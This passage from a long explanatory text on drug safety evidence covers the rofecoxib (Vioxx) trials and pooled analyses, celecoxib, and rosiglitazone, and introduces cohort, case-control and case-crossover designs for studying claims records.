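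This explanation for the clots was also uncertain. In a review of the trials then available, Mukherjee (2001) pointed out that COX-2 inhibitors might instead protect arteries, since inflammation contributes to arterial disease. Researchers have since found little COX-2 in the walls of healthy blood vessels, where COX-1 seems to predominate. The mouse study *Thrombosis Is Reduced by Inhibition of COX-1* proposes that fluid retention and raised blood pressure may explain the clots better. The review *Eicosanoids, prostacyclin and cyclooxygenase in the cardiovascular system* concluded that nobody fully understood how COX-2 protects the heart, even after almost 20 years of work.

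### The three heart attacks missing from the article

The VIGOR article in the New England Journal of Medicine left out three of the 20 heart attacks in patients taking rofecoxib and calculated its percentages from the other 17. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, had known about the three cases since 2001, when the FDA published updated data, but assumed that the authors had learned of them too late to include them. In November 2005, lawyers in the Vioxx litigation produced a Merck memorandum dated 5 July 2000. It showed that at least two of the authors had known about the cases more than four months before publication, while they could still revise the article. The editors published an expression of concern in December.

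The three heart attacks raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, but they had more effect on the article's claim about which patients were in danger. The article suggested that the difference between the drugs lay in a small group of VIGOR patients for whom doctors would normally prescribe low-dose aspirin because of their heart histories, although the trial did not allow it. This group accounted for only 4 percent of the patient-years on rofecoxib but eight of the heart attacks, while comparable patients on naproxen had none.

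| Patients with no need for aspirin | Rofecoxib | Naproxen | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 9 | 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) |
| With the three missing cases | 12 | 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

All three missing cases were in the lower-risk majority of patients. Neither confidence interval excludes a relative risk of 1, so the additional cases did not prove that the drug raised these patients' risk. But the published figures had not shown that it was safe for them either, because the interval included a tenfold increase in risk.

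The editors also found that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before the authors first submitted it. Curfman said a Merck editor had deleted the data, according to HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*.

Merck replied that the heart attacks had occurred after a cut-off date fixed in advance. The 11 authors who did not work for Merck gave the same defence and refused to issue a correction. The trial had counted heart events up to 10 February 2000 but stomach events for about a month longer. Claire Bombardier, the lead author, said that Merck had chosen the earlier date before the events happened, so that an outside committee would have time to review the heart cases. The editors called the arrangement an "untenable feature of trial design", the Canadian journal CMAJ (2006) reported, and complained that nobody had told them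 about the two dates. But another investigator, Thomas Schnitzer, said in the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the trial's independent safety board had set the date.

The missing cases barely changed the overall heart attack rate, as the VIGOR investigators said, because the early cut-off removed 14 percent of the patient-years on rofecoxib and 15 percent of the heart attacks. The different cut-off dates are harder to defend, because the trial counted the drug's benefit for a month longer than its main harm, and readers did not know this.

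Including the three missing heart attacks also weakens the argument that naproxen's protective effect explained the gap. With 17 heart attacks on Vioxx against 4 on naproxen, the lower end of the confidence interval for the relative risk is 1.39, so naproxen would have had to prevent at least 28 percent of heart attacks to explain the gap, a reduction aspirin can achieve. With 20 against 4, the minimum is 40 percent, which is more than aspirin achieves.

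James Wright, a Canadian drug researcher who was an expert witness for law firms suing Merck, blamed the journal too. He told CMAJ that it should have acted when the FDA published the figures in February 2001.

### APPROVe and the placebo group

Unlike VIGOR, APPROVe had a placebo group. It tested whether three years of rofecoxib would prevent adenomas, bowel polyps that can become cancerous, in people who had already had one removed. Such people don't need a daily painkiller, so half of them could take placebo without leaving pain untreated.

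Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported the trial's cardiovascular results in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*. Between February 2000 and November 2001, they assigned 1,287 patients to 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, the highest dose recommended for long-term use, and 1,299 to placebo. The average age was 59. They excluded anyone who had had a heart attack in the previous year or a stroke in the previous two. After the VIGOR results, they changed the rules so that up to a fifth of the patients could take low-dose aspirin. Outside experts, who did not know which treatment a patient had received, decided which events counted as clots.

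In APPROVe, there were 46 confirmed clotting events in 3,059 patient-years on rofecoxib and 26 in 3,327 patient-years on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). This amounts to about seven extra events for every 1,000 people who took rofecoxib for a year. Most of the excess came from heart attacks (21 against 9) and strokes caused by clots (11 against 6). The trial's leaders stopped treatment about two months before the planned end, on the advice of the outside safety board.

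Naproxen could not explain this gap. The result was also close to the 1.8 that VIGOR implied if naproxen was as protective as aspirin, although the two trials used different doses and enrolled different patients. By then, according to Bresalier and colleagues, a pooled analysis had also suggested that naproxen was unlikely to explain all of the VIGOR result.

The investigators checked whether higher blood pressure explained the harm. Systolic pressure, the higher of the two readings, rose by an average of 3.4 mm Hg on rofecoxib and fell by 0.5 on placebo. Adjusting for blood pressure throughout the trial lowered the relative risk only from 1.92 to 1.87, so blood pressure probably explained little of the harm. This counts against the main alternative to the prostacyclin theory, though readings taken every few months measure blood pressure only crudely.

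### Did the risk begin only after 18 months?

When Merck withdrew rofecoxib, it said the risk had appeared only after 18 months of daily treatment. That was reassuring for the many patients who had taken the drug for a few weeks or months. Bresalier and colleagues used these figures to make the same claim in their 2005 article.

| Months of treatment | Rofecoxib: events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Placebo: events (rate per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
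|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

The event rate on rofecoxib rose only modestly in the second half of the trial, and the relative risk jumped mainly because the placebo rate fell by two-thirds. At its earlier rate, the placebo group would have had about 18 events in the second half instead of 6. Rofecoxib cannot have caused that fall because these patients never took it, so chance is a likely explanation, perhaps helped by the loss of less healthy patients. The confidence intervals for the two halves also overlap. A constant relative risk of 1.92 fits both halves, and the data from the first 18 months do not rule out a doubling of the risk.

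The claim also relied on a statistical test. The standard method for such data, the Cox model, assumes that the relative risk stays the same throughout. To check this, statisticians let the relative risk vary with time:

relative risk at time *t* = exp(β + γ × *g*(*t*))

Here β sets the general level of the relative risk and γ measures how it changes over time. If γ is zero, the relative risk is constant. The analyst must choose the function *g*, and the trial's plan specified the logarithm of time. Bresalier and colleagues reported a significant change over time (*P* = 0.01).

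In June 2006 the journal published a correction. The test had used time itself, not its logarithm, according to HealthDay. A logarithm compresses later periods. On a scale from month 1 to month 36, months 18 to 36 take up about half of the ordinary scale but only a fifth of the logarithmic one, so the ordinary scale gives more weight to a gap that opens late, as this one appeared to. The correction also removed the statement that event rates had been similar for the first 18 months.

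The correction did not establish when the risk began, although some news reports suggested it had. The journal's own statistical consultant concluded only that the data could not show that a shorter course was safe, according to NEJM Clinician (2006). Nissen went further, writing in a letter to the journal that the curves for the two groups began to separate within four to six months.

Stephen Lagakos, a statistician, pointed to another problem in a commentary for the journal. More patients had stopped taking rofecoxib (32 percent) than placebo (25 percent), and the 2005 analysis excluded events more than 14 days after a patient's last tablet. Many of those who stopped had developed high blood pressure or swelling. If they were also the patients most likely to have a heart attack, those left on rofecoxib would have been unusually healthy, and the comparison would have understated the harm.

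The final analysis of APPROVe, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included participants who had stopped treatment early. The investigators sought at least a year of follow-up after treatment for everyone and obtained it for 84 percent. They counted heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular, haemorrhagic or unknown causes. These events occurred in 59 patients in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a relative risk of 1.79 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73). The relative risk did not change substantially over time. The investigators concluded that the data were compatible with a risk that rises early and persists for a year after treatment ends, although the excess in that year was not statistically significant on its own.

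VIGOR had already suggested an early risk. The gap between rofecoxib and naproxen opened after about a month, and Merck's analyses found no significant change in the relative risk afterwards. If rofecoxib's risk took 18 months to appear, then a protective effect of naproxen or the higher rofecoxib dose would have to explain VIGOR's result. Without that delay, harm from rofecoxib can explain much of the results of both trials.

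### Celecoxib and the rest of the class

Rofecoxib was one of several COX-2 inhibitors. The others should cause the same harm if it came from blocking COX-2, but might be safe if it came from something peculiar to rofecoxib.

Celecoxib, which Pfizer sold as Celebrex, had not shown an increased risk in CLASS, its large arthritis trial. But CLASS differed from VIGOR in ways that could have hidden such a risk. Patients could take low-dose aspirin, and one of the comparison drugs was ibuprofen, which researchers later suspected of weakening aspirin's protection, according to *Cardiovascular and Cerebrovascular Events*, the report on the heart results of ADAPT.

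A polyp trial much like APPROVe produced a clearer result. Investigators assigned 2,035 patients to placebo or one of two doses of celecoxib and followed them for about three years. *Cardiovascular risk associated with celecoxib in a clinical trial* (2005) reports the numbers of heart attacks, strokes, cases of heart failure and cardiovascular deaths.

| Treatment | Patients with an event | Relative risk (95% interval) |
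|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 7 of 679 (1.0%) | 1 |
| Celecoxib 200 mg twice a day | 16 of 685 (2.3%) | 2.3 (0.9 to 5.5) |
| Celecoxib 400 mg twice a day | 23 of 671 (3.4%) | 3.4 (1.4 to 7.8) |

Pfizer announced in December 2004 that it was ending the trial, less than three months after the withdrawal of rofecoxib. The confidence intervals are wide because there were only 46 events, and the lower dose alone does not clearly differ from placebo. Chance is a less likely explanation because the risk rose with dose and another drug with the same action gave a similar result. The rise with dose also suggests that a lower dose might add little risk.

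PRECISION, published in 2016, compared celecoxib at such a dose with naproxen and ibuprofen in about 24,000 arthritis patients who had heart disease or a raised risk of it. Most patients on celecoxib took about 200 mg a day, half the lower dose in the polyp trial. The trial tested whether celecoxib was non-inferior, meaning that the confidence interval ruled out an excess of events larger than a margin fixed in advance. The review *Different Chemical Structures and Physiological/Pathological Roles of Cyclooxygenases* notes that celecoxib met this criterion.

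Like VIGOR, PRECISION had no placebo group. It showed that moderate doses of celecoxib were about as safe for the heart as two common painkillers, which may not be harmless themselves. Almost every drug that blocks COX-2, including the older NSAIDs that also block COX-1, seems to promote clotting to some degree. The harm was therefore probably not unique to rofecoxib, but it varied with the drug and the dose. No trial of PRECISION's size has included rofecoxib.

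### What a single trial can and cannot settle

A randomised trial's result applies to the doses tested and the people enrolled. APPROVe established that 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, taken for up to three years, caused more clotting events than placebo in people with a history of polyps. It could not show how many extra events to expect in people with arthritis. Rheumatoid arthritis raises the risk of heart disease, so the same relative risk would mean more extra events among those patients.

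APPROVe did not establish which patients were most at risk. Rofecoxib appeared to multiply the risk by 9.6 in patients with a history of arterial disease and by 1.6 in the rest, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. So few patients with a history of arterial disease had events that the confidence interval for the first figure was 1.4 to 416. With ten deaths in each arm, the trial also could not show whether the drug shortened lives.

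Most arthritis patients were choosing between rofecoxib and another painkiller, not placebo. VIGOR compared rofecoxib only with naproxen, and at twice rofecoxib's usual long-term dose. The difference in risk between two active drugs may be small, and detecting a small difference takes many events. The formula that gives 65 events for detecting a doubling of risk gives about 456 for a 30 percent increase. At a background rate of 1 event per 100 patient-years, that means roughly 40,000 patient-years, more than six times as many as in APPROVe.

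## Pooling the trials

Merck ran dozens of randomised trials of rofecoxib besides VIGOR and APPROVe. Most were too small or too short to show much about heart attacks on their own, but a pooled analysis can combine their results. After the withdrawal, researchers and Merck argued over whether pooling the trials as they finished would have revealed the danger by the end of 2000, almost four years before sales stopped.

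### Adding trials in date order

An analyst who pools trials does not simply add up all the patients. The usual method calculates the relative risk within each trial and then averages the results, giving most weight to the trials with the most events:

ln(pooled relative risk) = Σ(*w* × ln(relative risk in each trial)) / Σ*w*

The weight *w* is 1 divided by the square of the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of a trial's result. The method compares patients only with others in the same trial, so it keeps the benefit of randomisation.

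A cumulative pooled analysis repeats the calculation each time results from a new trial become available. It shows what an analyst could have known on any date, including when the confidence interval first excluded a relative risk of 1. Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, did this about five weeks after rofecoxib's withdrawal. They dated each trial by when its heart data first became available to the FDA, at a major conference or in a journal. They counted heart attacks in trials of arthritis and back pain, whatever rofecoxib was compared with.

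| Latest data added | Patients so far | Heart attacks so far | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine early comparisons | 5,193 | 16 | 0.855 |
| VIGOR | 13,269 | 40 | 0.070 |
| Osteoarthritis trial against placebo and nabumetone | 14,247 | 44 | 0.034 |
| Rheumatoid arthritis trial against placebo and naproxen | 15,156 | 46 | 0.025 |
| ADVANTAGE, an osteoarthritis trial against naproxen | 20,742 | 52 | 0.010 |
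| Three further sets of results in 2001 | 21,432 | 64 | 0.007 |

VIGOR's own interval for heart attacks excluded 1, but when Jüni and colleagues added it to the earlier trials, the pooled P value (the chance of a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect) was still 0.070, because the small early trials had shown no excess. Pooling can therefore delay the detection of harm as well as speed it up. At the end of 2000 the pooled relative risk was 2.30 (95% interval 1.22 to 4.33), and Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier than it did.

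### Repeated looks and false alarms

If a drug has no effect on heart attacks and an analyst tests for one at the usual 5 percent level whenever a trial reports, a single test has a 1 in 20 chance of a false alarm. Each further test raises the chance of at least one false alarm. In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated this overall chance for tests done at equal intervals as data accumulate.

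| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Ten separate experiments would give at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. Ten looks at a single experiment would do so less often because each look reuses the earlier data.

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at every look. Under a rule that the statistician Stuart Pocock published in 1977, an analyst planning ten looks should report a signal only if P falls below about 0.011. For 16 looks, as in the rofecoxib analysis, the threshold is about 0.008. Jüni and colleagues reported unadjusted P values of 0.010 at the end of 2000, which narrowly misses that threshold, and 0.007 in 2001, which meets it. Pocock's rule is probably too strict here, because nine of the looks came before VIGOR, when there had been only 16 heart attacks. Correcting for repeated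 looks therefore delays the signal by months rather than years.

This kind of correction does not account for hindsight. Jüni and colleagues chose to count heart attacks after VIGOR had drawn attention to them, and 24 of the 64 they counted came from VIGOR. An analyst who had started in 1998 might have chosen strokes instead and found no increased risk.

### Four analyses of the same drug

The first published challenge to rofecoxib's heart safety came in August 2001, from the cardiologists Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol. They reviewed VIGOR, two smaller rofecoxib trials and CLASS, the large celecoxib trial. VIGOR had no placebo group, so they used 23,407 people without known heart disease who had taken placebo in aspirin trials. The heart attack rate was 0.52 percent a year in that group, 0.74 percent on rofecoxib in VIGOR and 0.80 percent on celecoxib in CLASS. The comparison was not randomised,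 and it was unfair to rofecoxib because VIGOR's patients had rheumatoid arthritis, which itself raises the risk of heart disease. The cardiologists called for a trial designed to measure heart risk, and for caution in patients already at risk.

Merck had already started pooling its own trials in September 2000, according to its 2005 briefing, *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information*. It combined all its suitable trials of at least four weeks with interim data from two unfinished Alzheimer's trials, covering more than 28,000 patients. Merck showed the results to the FDA's advisers in February 2001 and updated the analysis until 2003. It compared rofecoxib separately with naproxen, with other NSAIDs and with placebo.

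In November 2004, Merck's chief executive told the Senate that, until APPROVe, the combined trials had shown no difference between rofecoxib and placebo in confirmed heart events. Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues tested this claim in a fourth analysis, published in 2009, using published and unpublished placebo-controlled trials (Medical Xpress, 2009).

| Analysis | Trials | Comparator | Events counted | First clear signal |
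|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) | 4, including one of celecoxib | Naproxen in VIGOR, and placebo patients from aspirin trials | Mainly heart attacks | VIGOR, in 2000 |
| Merck (from September 2000) | All suitable trials, over 28,000 patients | Naproxen, other NSAIDs and placebo, kept apart | Heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from vascular or unknown causes | Against naproxen, 2000; against placebo, none before APPROVe |
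| Jüni and colleagues (2004) | 18 trials, 25,273 patients | All comparators together | Heart attacks | 2000 |
| Ross and colleagues (2009) | 30 trials, 20,152 patients | Placebo only | Clotting events reported by trial doctors, and deaths from any cause | June 2001 |

### Why they disagree about 2000

Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparator. When Jüni and colleagues split their data by comparator, the relative risk of a heart attack was 2.93 against naproxen (1.36 to 6.33), 1.55 against other NSAIDs (0.55 to 4.36) and 1.04 against placebo (0.34 to 3.12). The three figures did not differ significantly (P = 0.41), so they took the combined figure, 2.24, as the effect of the drug. But with only 64 heart attacks, the test could have detected only a very large difference. The results are consistent with Merck's view that naproxen protected the heart, and also with a drug that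 doubled the risk against every comparator.

Merck published its pooled results in *Circulation* in 2001. The relative risk was 1.69 against naproxen (1.07 to 2.69), 0.79 against other NSAIDs (0.40 to 1.55) and 0.84 against placebo (0.51 to 1.38). The placebo result was evidence against a doubling of risk. It came largely from the Alzheimer's trials, which Jüni and colleagues left out because their analysis covered only arthritis and back pain.

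The choice of events mattered almost as much. Merck combined heart attacks, strokes and deaths into one count because outside experts had not checked the events in its early trials, and these three are hard to mistake for anything else. But the combined count is less sensitive. In the trials that Jüni and colleagues pooled, rofecoxib had no visible effect on strokes (relative risk 1.02), so adding strokes and deaths to the heart attacks reduced the relative risk from 2.24 to 1.55.

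The same thing happened with the naproxen explanation for VIGOR. On Merck's combined count, naproxen patients had 49 percent fewer events than rofecoxib patients, with a confidence interval from 9 to 71 percent. Merck pointed out that aspirin's effect falls within that range, but the range for heart attacks alone excludes it.

Ross's team avoided the naproxen problem by using only placebo comparisons.

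| Data up to | Relative risk (95% interval) | P value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) | < 0.001 |

The estimate for December 2000 is higher than the later ones but much less certain. The figure for June 2001 only just reaches the usual threshold for significance. If these were the only four looks, Pocock's rule would require P below about 0.018, which even the April 2002 result narrowly misses. The placebo trials therefore gave reason for concern in 2001 and 2002, but strong evidence appears only in the last row, which includes APPROVe.

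### Merck's objections

Andreas Moan of Merck's Norwegian subsidiary replied to Jüni and colleagues in the journal of the Norwegian Medical Association. In *Kunne Vioxx ha vært trukket tidligere?* ("Could Vioxx have been withdrawn earlier?", 2005), he argued that they had pooled data that cannot properly be combined. He quoted the Swedish drug regulator, which had reviewed their analysis. It concluded that before APPROVe no controlled data suggested that rofecoxib and placebo differed in heart attack risk, so there had been no basis for withdrawing the drug earlier.

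Jüni and colleagues found a relative risk of 1.04 for heart attacks against placebo, which agrees with the regulator's point. But the confidence interval extended to 3.12, so the data could not show that rofecoxib was as safe as placebo. Merging comparators is also legitimate if the aim is to find out whether patients have more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on whatever else they might take. It misleads only if readers take the combined figure as the risk compared with no treatment.

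Merck also called the study "not comprehensive or new" at the time and complained that it omitted two important trials, according to KFF Health News' *Problems With Vioxx Were Known Four Years Before Drug Was Withdrawn*. Fox News reported that the company described the results as essentially consistent with its own published analyses. This was fair for the comparison with naproxen, where Merck had also found a significant excess. In 2001 the company and its critics had much the same numbers but disagreed about what caused them.

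Matthias Egger, one of Jüni's co-authors, suspected that the company's own assessment of events had hidden some of the harm. The relative risk was 3.88 in trials where an outside committee checked the heart events and 0.79 in the others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.011), but VIGOR and most of the other naproxen trials had outside committees, so this grouping partly overlaps with the grouping by comparator.

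Merck objected to both Ross's team and its method. MDedge reported that all the authors were or had been consultants to people suing the company. In *Nothing is more important than patient safety*, a letter to the Irish Times on behalf of Merck, Rogers complained that the team had ignored the outside committees' verdicts, counted electrocutions, infections and injuries, and included events long after patients stopped treatment.

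Events unrelated to the drug should on average be equally common in both groups, which would pull the relative risk towards 1 and hide harm. But counting deaths from any cause could have raised the relative risk, because more patients died on rofecoxib than on placebo in the Alzheimer's trials. The figure of 1.43 therefore covers more than clotting and cannot directly refute a statement about confirmed heart events.

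By the end of 2000, the pooled trials had established that patients had more heart attacks on rofecoxib than on naproxen, but not that rofecoxib was worse than placebo or diclofenac. The naproxen result was enough to justify a prominent warning and to steer patients with heart disease towards other drugs. Withdrawing the drug then would have meant acting on a probable but unproven harm. That would have been defensible for a painkiller with many substitutes, but other readings of the data were also reasonable.

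The case for acting early is stronger if one considers who was taking the drug. The trials enrolled mostly people with healthy hearts, and their comparison groups had a median of 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. Among middle-aged and elderly people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, the rate was 11.6. The number of extra heart attacks is the background rate multiplied by the relative risk minus 1:

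Trial patients: 1.45 × 1.24 = 1.8 per 1,000 patient-years, or one for every 556 people treated for a year

Tennessee patients: 11.6 × 1.24 = 14.4 per 1,000 patient-years, or one for every 70

Jüni and colleagues assumed that the relative risk was the same in both groups. If it was, an excess that looked small in the trials would have been large in ordinary use.

### The class-wide pooling of 2013

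A much larger analysis later resolved part of the argument about comparators. In 2013 the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration pooled individual patient records from 280 trials of NSAIDs against placebo and 474 trials of one NSAID against another. COX-2 inhibitors, or coxibs, raised the risk of major vascular events (heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths).

| Drug, usually at high dose | Major vascular events, relative to placebo (95% interval) | Serious upper stomach and bowel complications, relative to placebo |
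|---|---|---|
| COX-2 inhibitors | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.66) | 1.81 |
| Diclofenac | 1.41 (1.12 to 1.78) | 1.89 |
| Ibuprofen | 1.44 (0.89 to 2.33) | 3.97 |
| Naproxen | 0.93 (0.69 to 1.27) | 4.22 |

For every 1,000 people who took a COX-2 inhibitor or diclofenac for a year, about three more had a major vascular event than among those on placebo, and one of those three events was fatal.

The diclofenac result helps explain why Merck's comparisons with other NSAIDs had looked reassuring. Diclofenac was one of the main comparators, and it seems to be about as risky as the COX-2 inhibitors.

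The best estimate from the pooled trials was that naproxen reduced vascular events by 7 percent. If rofecoxib were harmless, naproxen would have had to reduce them by 58 percent to explain the VIGOR result. The interval around the estimate included a reduction of up to 31 percent, about what aspirin achieves, so the pooling did not rule out some protection. Few long trials had compared naproxen directly with placebo, and much of the estimate came indirectly from trials comparing COX-2 inhibitors with placebo or with naproxen. Naproxen also quadrupled the risk of serious stomach and bowel complications, so doctors choosing between the drugs had to weigh those complications against vascular events.

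### Rosiglitazone and a signal from 158 heart attacks

The FDA approved rosiglitazone, a pill that lowers blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, five days after it approved rofecoxib. GlaxoSmithKline sold rosiglitazone as Avandia. In May 2007 Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski published a pooled analysis of 42 trials in the New England Journal of Medicine. They found an odds ratio for heart attacks of 1.43, which is nearly the same as the relative risk because heart attacks were rare in these trials.

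| Trials | Heart attacks on rosiglitazone | Heart attacks on comparators | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADOPT | 27 of 1,456 | 41 of 2,895 | 1.33 (0.80 to 2.21) |
| DREAM | 15 of 2,635 | 9 of 2,634 | 1.65 (0.74 to 3.68) |
| Smaller trials | 44 of 10,285 | 22 of 6,106 | 1.45 (0.88 to 2.39) |
| All, pooled | 86 | 72 | 1.43 (1.03 to 1.98) |

Adding up the columns instead makes rosiglitazone look slightly protective, since 0.60 percent of all patients on the drug had heart attacks, compared with 0.62 percent of those on comparators. This happens because ADOPT, a long trial with many heart attacks per patient, assigned two patients to a comparator for every one on rosiglitazone, which inflates the comparators' overall rate. Comparing patients only within their own trial removes the distortion.

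The pooled result was fragile all the same. Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method, which compares the number of heart attacks observed on the drug (*O*) with the number expected if the drug made no difference (*E*):

odds ratio = exp[(*O* − *E*) / *V*], with a 95 percent interval of exp[(*O* − *E*) / *V* ± 1.96 / √*V*]

*V* is the variance of the difference. The published figures imply that *V* was about 36 and that about 73 heart attacks were expected, against the 86 observed. If two of the 158 heart attacks had instead happened to patients on a comparator, *O* − *E* would have been 11, the interval would have started at 0.98, and the result would not have been statistically significant. The result was this fragile even though most of the trials had not set out to count heart attacks and they had no common procedure for confirming them.

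### The trials with no events

Forty-eight trials met Nissen and Wolski's criteria, but they left out six in which nobody had a heart attack or died of heart disease. In the Peto method, a trial with no such events has a variance of zero and adds nothing to the result.

Leaving out trials with no heart attacks is reasonable when estimating the factor by which the drug multiplies the risk. If none of the 300 people in a trial had a heart attack, the drug could still halve the risk or double it. But those trials help in estimating how many extra heart attacks to expect, since they show that the risk was low on both treatments.

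Diamond, Bax and Kaul reanalysed the data in the Annals of Internal Medicine later in 2007. They included the trials without events by adding a small number to each cell of the table, which is called a continuity correction. Their odds ratios were lower and no longer statistically significant.

The correction has a flaw of its own when the groups are unequal. Take a trial with 200 patients on the drug, 100 on a comparator and no heart attacks. Adding a half to each cell gives

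odds ratio = (0.5 × 100.5) / (200.5 × 0.5) = 0.50

If nobody in a trial had a heart attack, adding the same small number of events to both groups makes the drug appear to halve the risk when its group is twice as large. Many of the smaller rosiglitazone trials had more patients on the drug than on the comparator, so this correction could hide harm. Statisticians have proposed corrections that allow for group size, but trials with almost no events provide little information under any method. Competent analysts disagreed about which method to use, and that choice determined whether the pooled result was statistically significant.

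### RECORD, the restrictions and their removal

GlaxoSmithKline was already running a trial that might answer the question. The trial, RECORD, was required by European regulators and assigned 4,447 people with diabetes to either rosiglitazone plus one standard drug or a combination of two standard drugs. In 2009 its investigators reported 321 hospital admissions or deaths from cardiovascular causes in the rosiglitazone group and 323 in the comparison group, a relative risk of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.16). For heart attacks alone, the relative risk was 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63), a range that includes both no effect and the increase Nissen and Wolski had found.

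RECORD had a serious weakness. Doctors and patients knew who was taking which drug, which could influence the symptoms doctors sent to the committee that judged the events. In 2010 Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, went through case files and reported possible heart problems in patients taking rosiglitazone that the trial had not counted. That year Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis to 56 trials, including RECORD. The odds ratio for heart attacks fell to 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63), and the excess of cardiovascular deaths they had suspected in 2007 disappeared.

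In November 2007 the FDA added a boxed warning about heart attacks to rosiglitazone's label, which described the evidence as inconclusive. In July 2010, 12 of 33 FDA advisers voted to withdraw the drug, 10 to restrict its supply, and most of the rest to keep it on sale with or without stronger warnings. That September the FDA limited rosiglitazone to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, under a restricted-use programme (REMS). The European Medicines Agency recommended suspending it on the same day. The pooled trials were the main randomised evidence of harm, though the FDA also had a large study of Medicare records. RECORD, the main evidence against harm, had lost much of its credibility.

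The FDA then ordered an independent re-examination of RECORD. Researchers at Duke University reassessed the events from the patients' records without knowing who had taken which drug. They found a relative risk of 0.95 (0.78 to 1.17) for heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death, almost the same as the 0.93 in the original data. The FDA lifted the limits on prescribing in November 2013 and ended the remaining programme in December 2015.

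The re-examination countered the charge that biased judging had hidden the harm, but it could not recover events that nobody had recorded. It also did not disprove the 2007 estimate, because RECORD had too few heart attacks to rule out a 40 percent increase. The FDA had changed its view of how much doubt justified a restriction. Rosiglitazone's effect on heart failure was never in serious dispute. The drug doubled the risk in RECORD, and the boxed warning about heart failure stayed on the label.

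## Studies of health records and insurance claims

The rofecoxib trials, even when pooled, mostly enrolled people with healthy hearts. Researchers studied ordinary patients through health records and claims, the bills that pharmacies and hospitals send to insurers. These records cover everyone who collected a prescription, whether or not a doctor suspected that the drug caused harm, so researchers can calculate rates, which they cannot do from spontaneous reports. These studies are prone to confounding because doctors chose each patient's treatment rather than assigning it at random.

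### Three ways to make the comparison

The most direct method is a cohort study, in which researchers identify people who took a drug and people who did not, follow both groups through the records and compare their event rates. Wayne Ray of Vanderbilt University and his colleagues did this with records from Tennessee's Medicaid programme, which insures people on low incomes. Their data covered 10,298 patient-years on COX-2 inhibitors and 237,975 on no NSAID, according to *A Modern Day Faustus* (2002), a commentary on their study.

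A nested case-control study gives much the same result as an analysis of the full cohort but uses far fewer records. Researchers find everyone in the cohort who had a heart attack (the cases). For each case, they pick a few people of the same age and sex who were still under observation on the date of the heart attack and had not had one by then (the controls). Then they check who was taking the drug on that date. If the drug had no effect on heart attack risk, cases and controls should have been taking it equally often.

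David Graham of the FDA's Office of Drug Safety ran such a study with Kaiser Permanente, an American health plan with about six million members in California. His team published it as *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death in patients treated* (2005). From 1.39 million members who had filled a prescription for an NSAID, the researchers identified 8,143 who had a heart attack that put them in hospital or who died suddenly of heart disease. They compared these cases with 31,496 controls. Ten cases and eight controls were taking more than 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, while 4,658 cases and 18,720 controls had finished their last NSAID prescription more than 60 days earlier. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

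(10 × 18,720) / (8 × 4,658) = 5.0

Because the controls came from the people at risk on the date of each case, this odds ratio estimates the relative risk.

A case-crossover study includes only people who had the adverse event, so it needs no separate control group. It compares each patient's use of the drug just before the event with the same patient's use some months earlier. Patients who took the drug in both periods, or in neither, do not affect the estimate. If 300 patients took it only in the period just before the event and 150 only in the earlier period, the estimated relative risk is 300/150, or 2.

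Because each patient is their own control, differences such as sex, genes and long-standing illness cancel out, but changes over time can still bias the result. More patients take a new drug each month, so more heart attack patients will be taking it just before their heart attack than half a year earlier, even if it is harmless. Suppose 20 percent of patients take a harmless drug in the later period and 10 percent in the earlier one, and use in one period does not affect use in the other. Among 1,000 heart attack patients, about 180 will have taken it only in the later period and 80 only in the earlier one, so the relative risk will appear to be 2.25.

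### How confounding altered the Kaiser results

Doctors prescribed rofecoxib and celecoxib for the same complaints, but Kaiser's celecoxib users had more heart disease. Among the controls, 6 percent of those on celecoxib had been in hospital with heart or circulatory disease in the previous year, compared with 3 percent of those on rofecoxib, and more of the celecoxib group took heart medicines. Because of this confounding, a simple comparison of the two drugs would have made rofecoxib look safer than it was.

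To correct for this, Graham's team used each patient's admissions, emergency visits, diagnoses and prescriptions to calculate a heart risk score. People in the highest group had twelve times the risk of those in the lowest. The researchers then accounted for the score when comparing the drugs.

| Current treatment | Cases | Controls | Odds ratio before adjustment | After adjustment (95% interval) |
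|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for over 60 days | 4,658 | 18,720 | 1 | 1 |
| Celecoxib | 126 | 491 | 1.05 | 0.84 (0.67 to 1.04) |
| Naproxen | 367 | 1,409 | 1.07 | 1.14 (1.00 to 1.30) |
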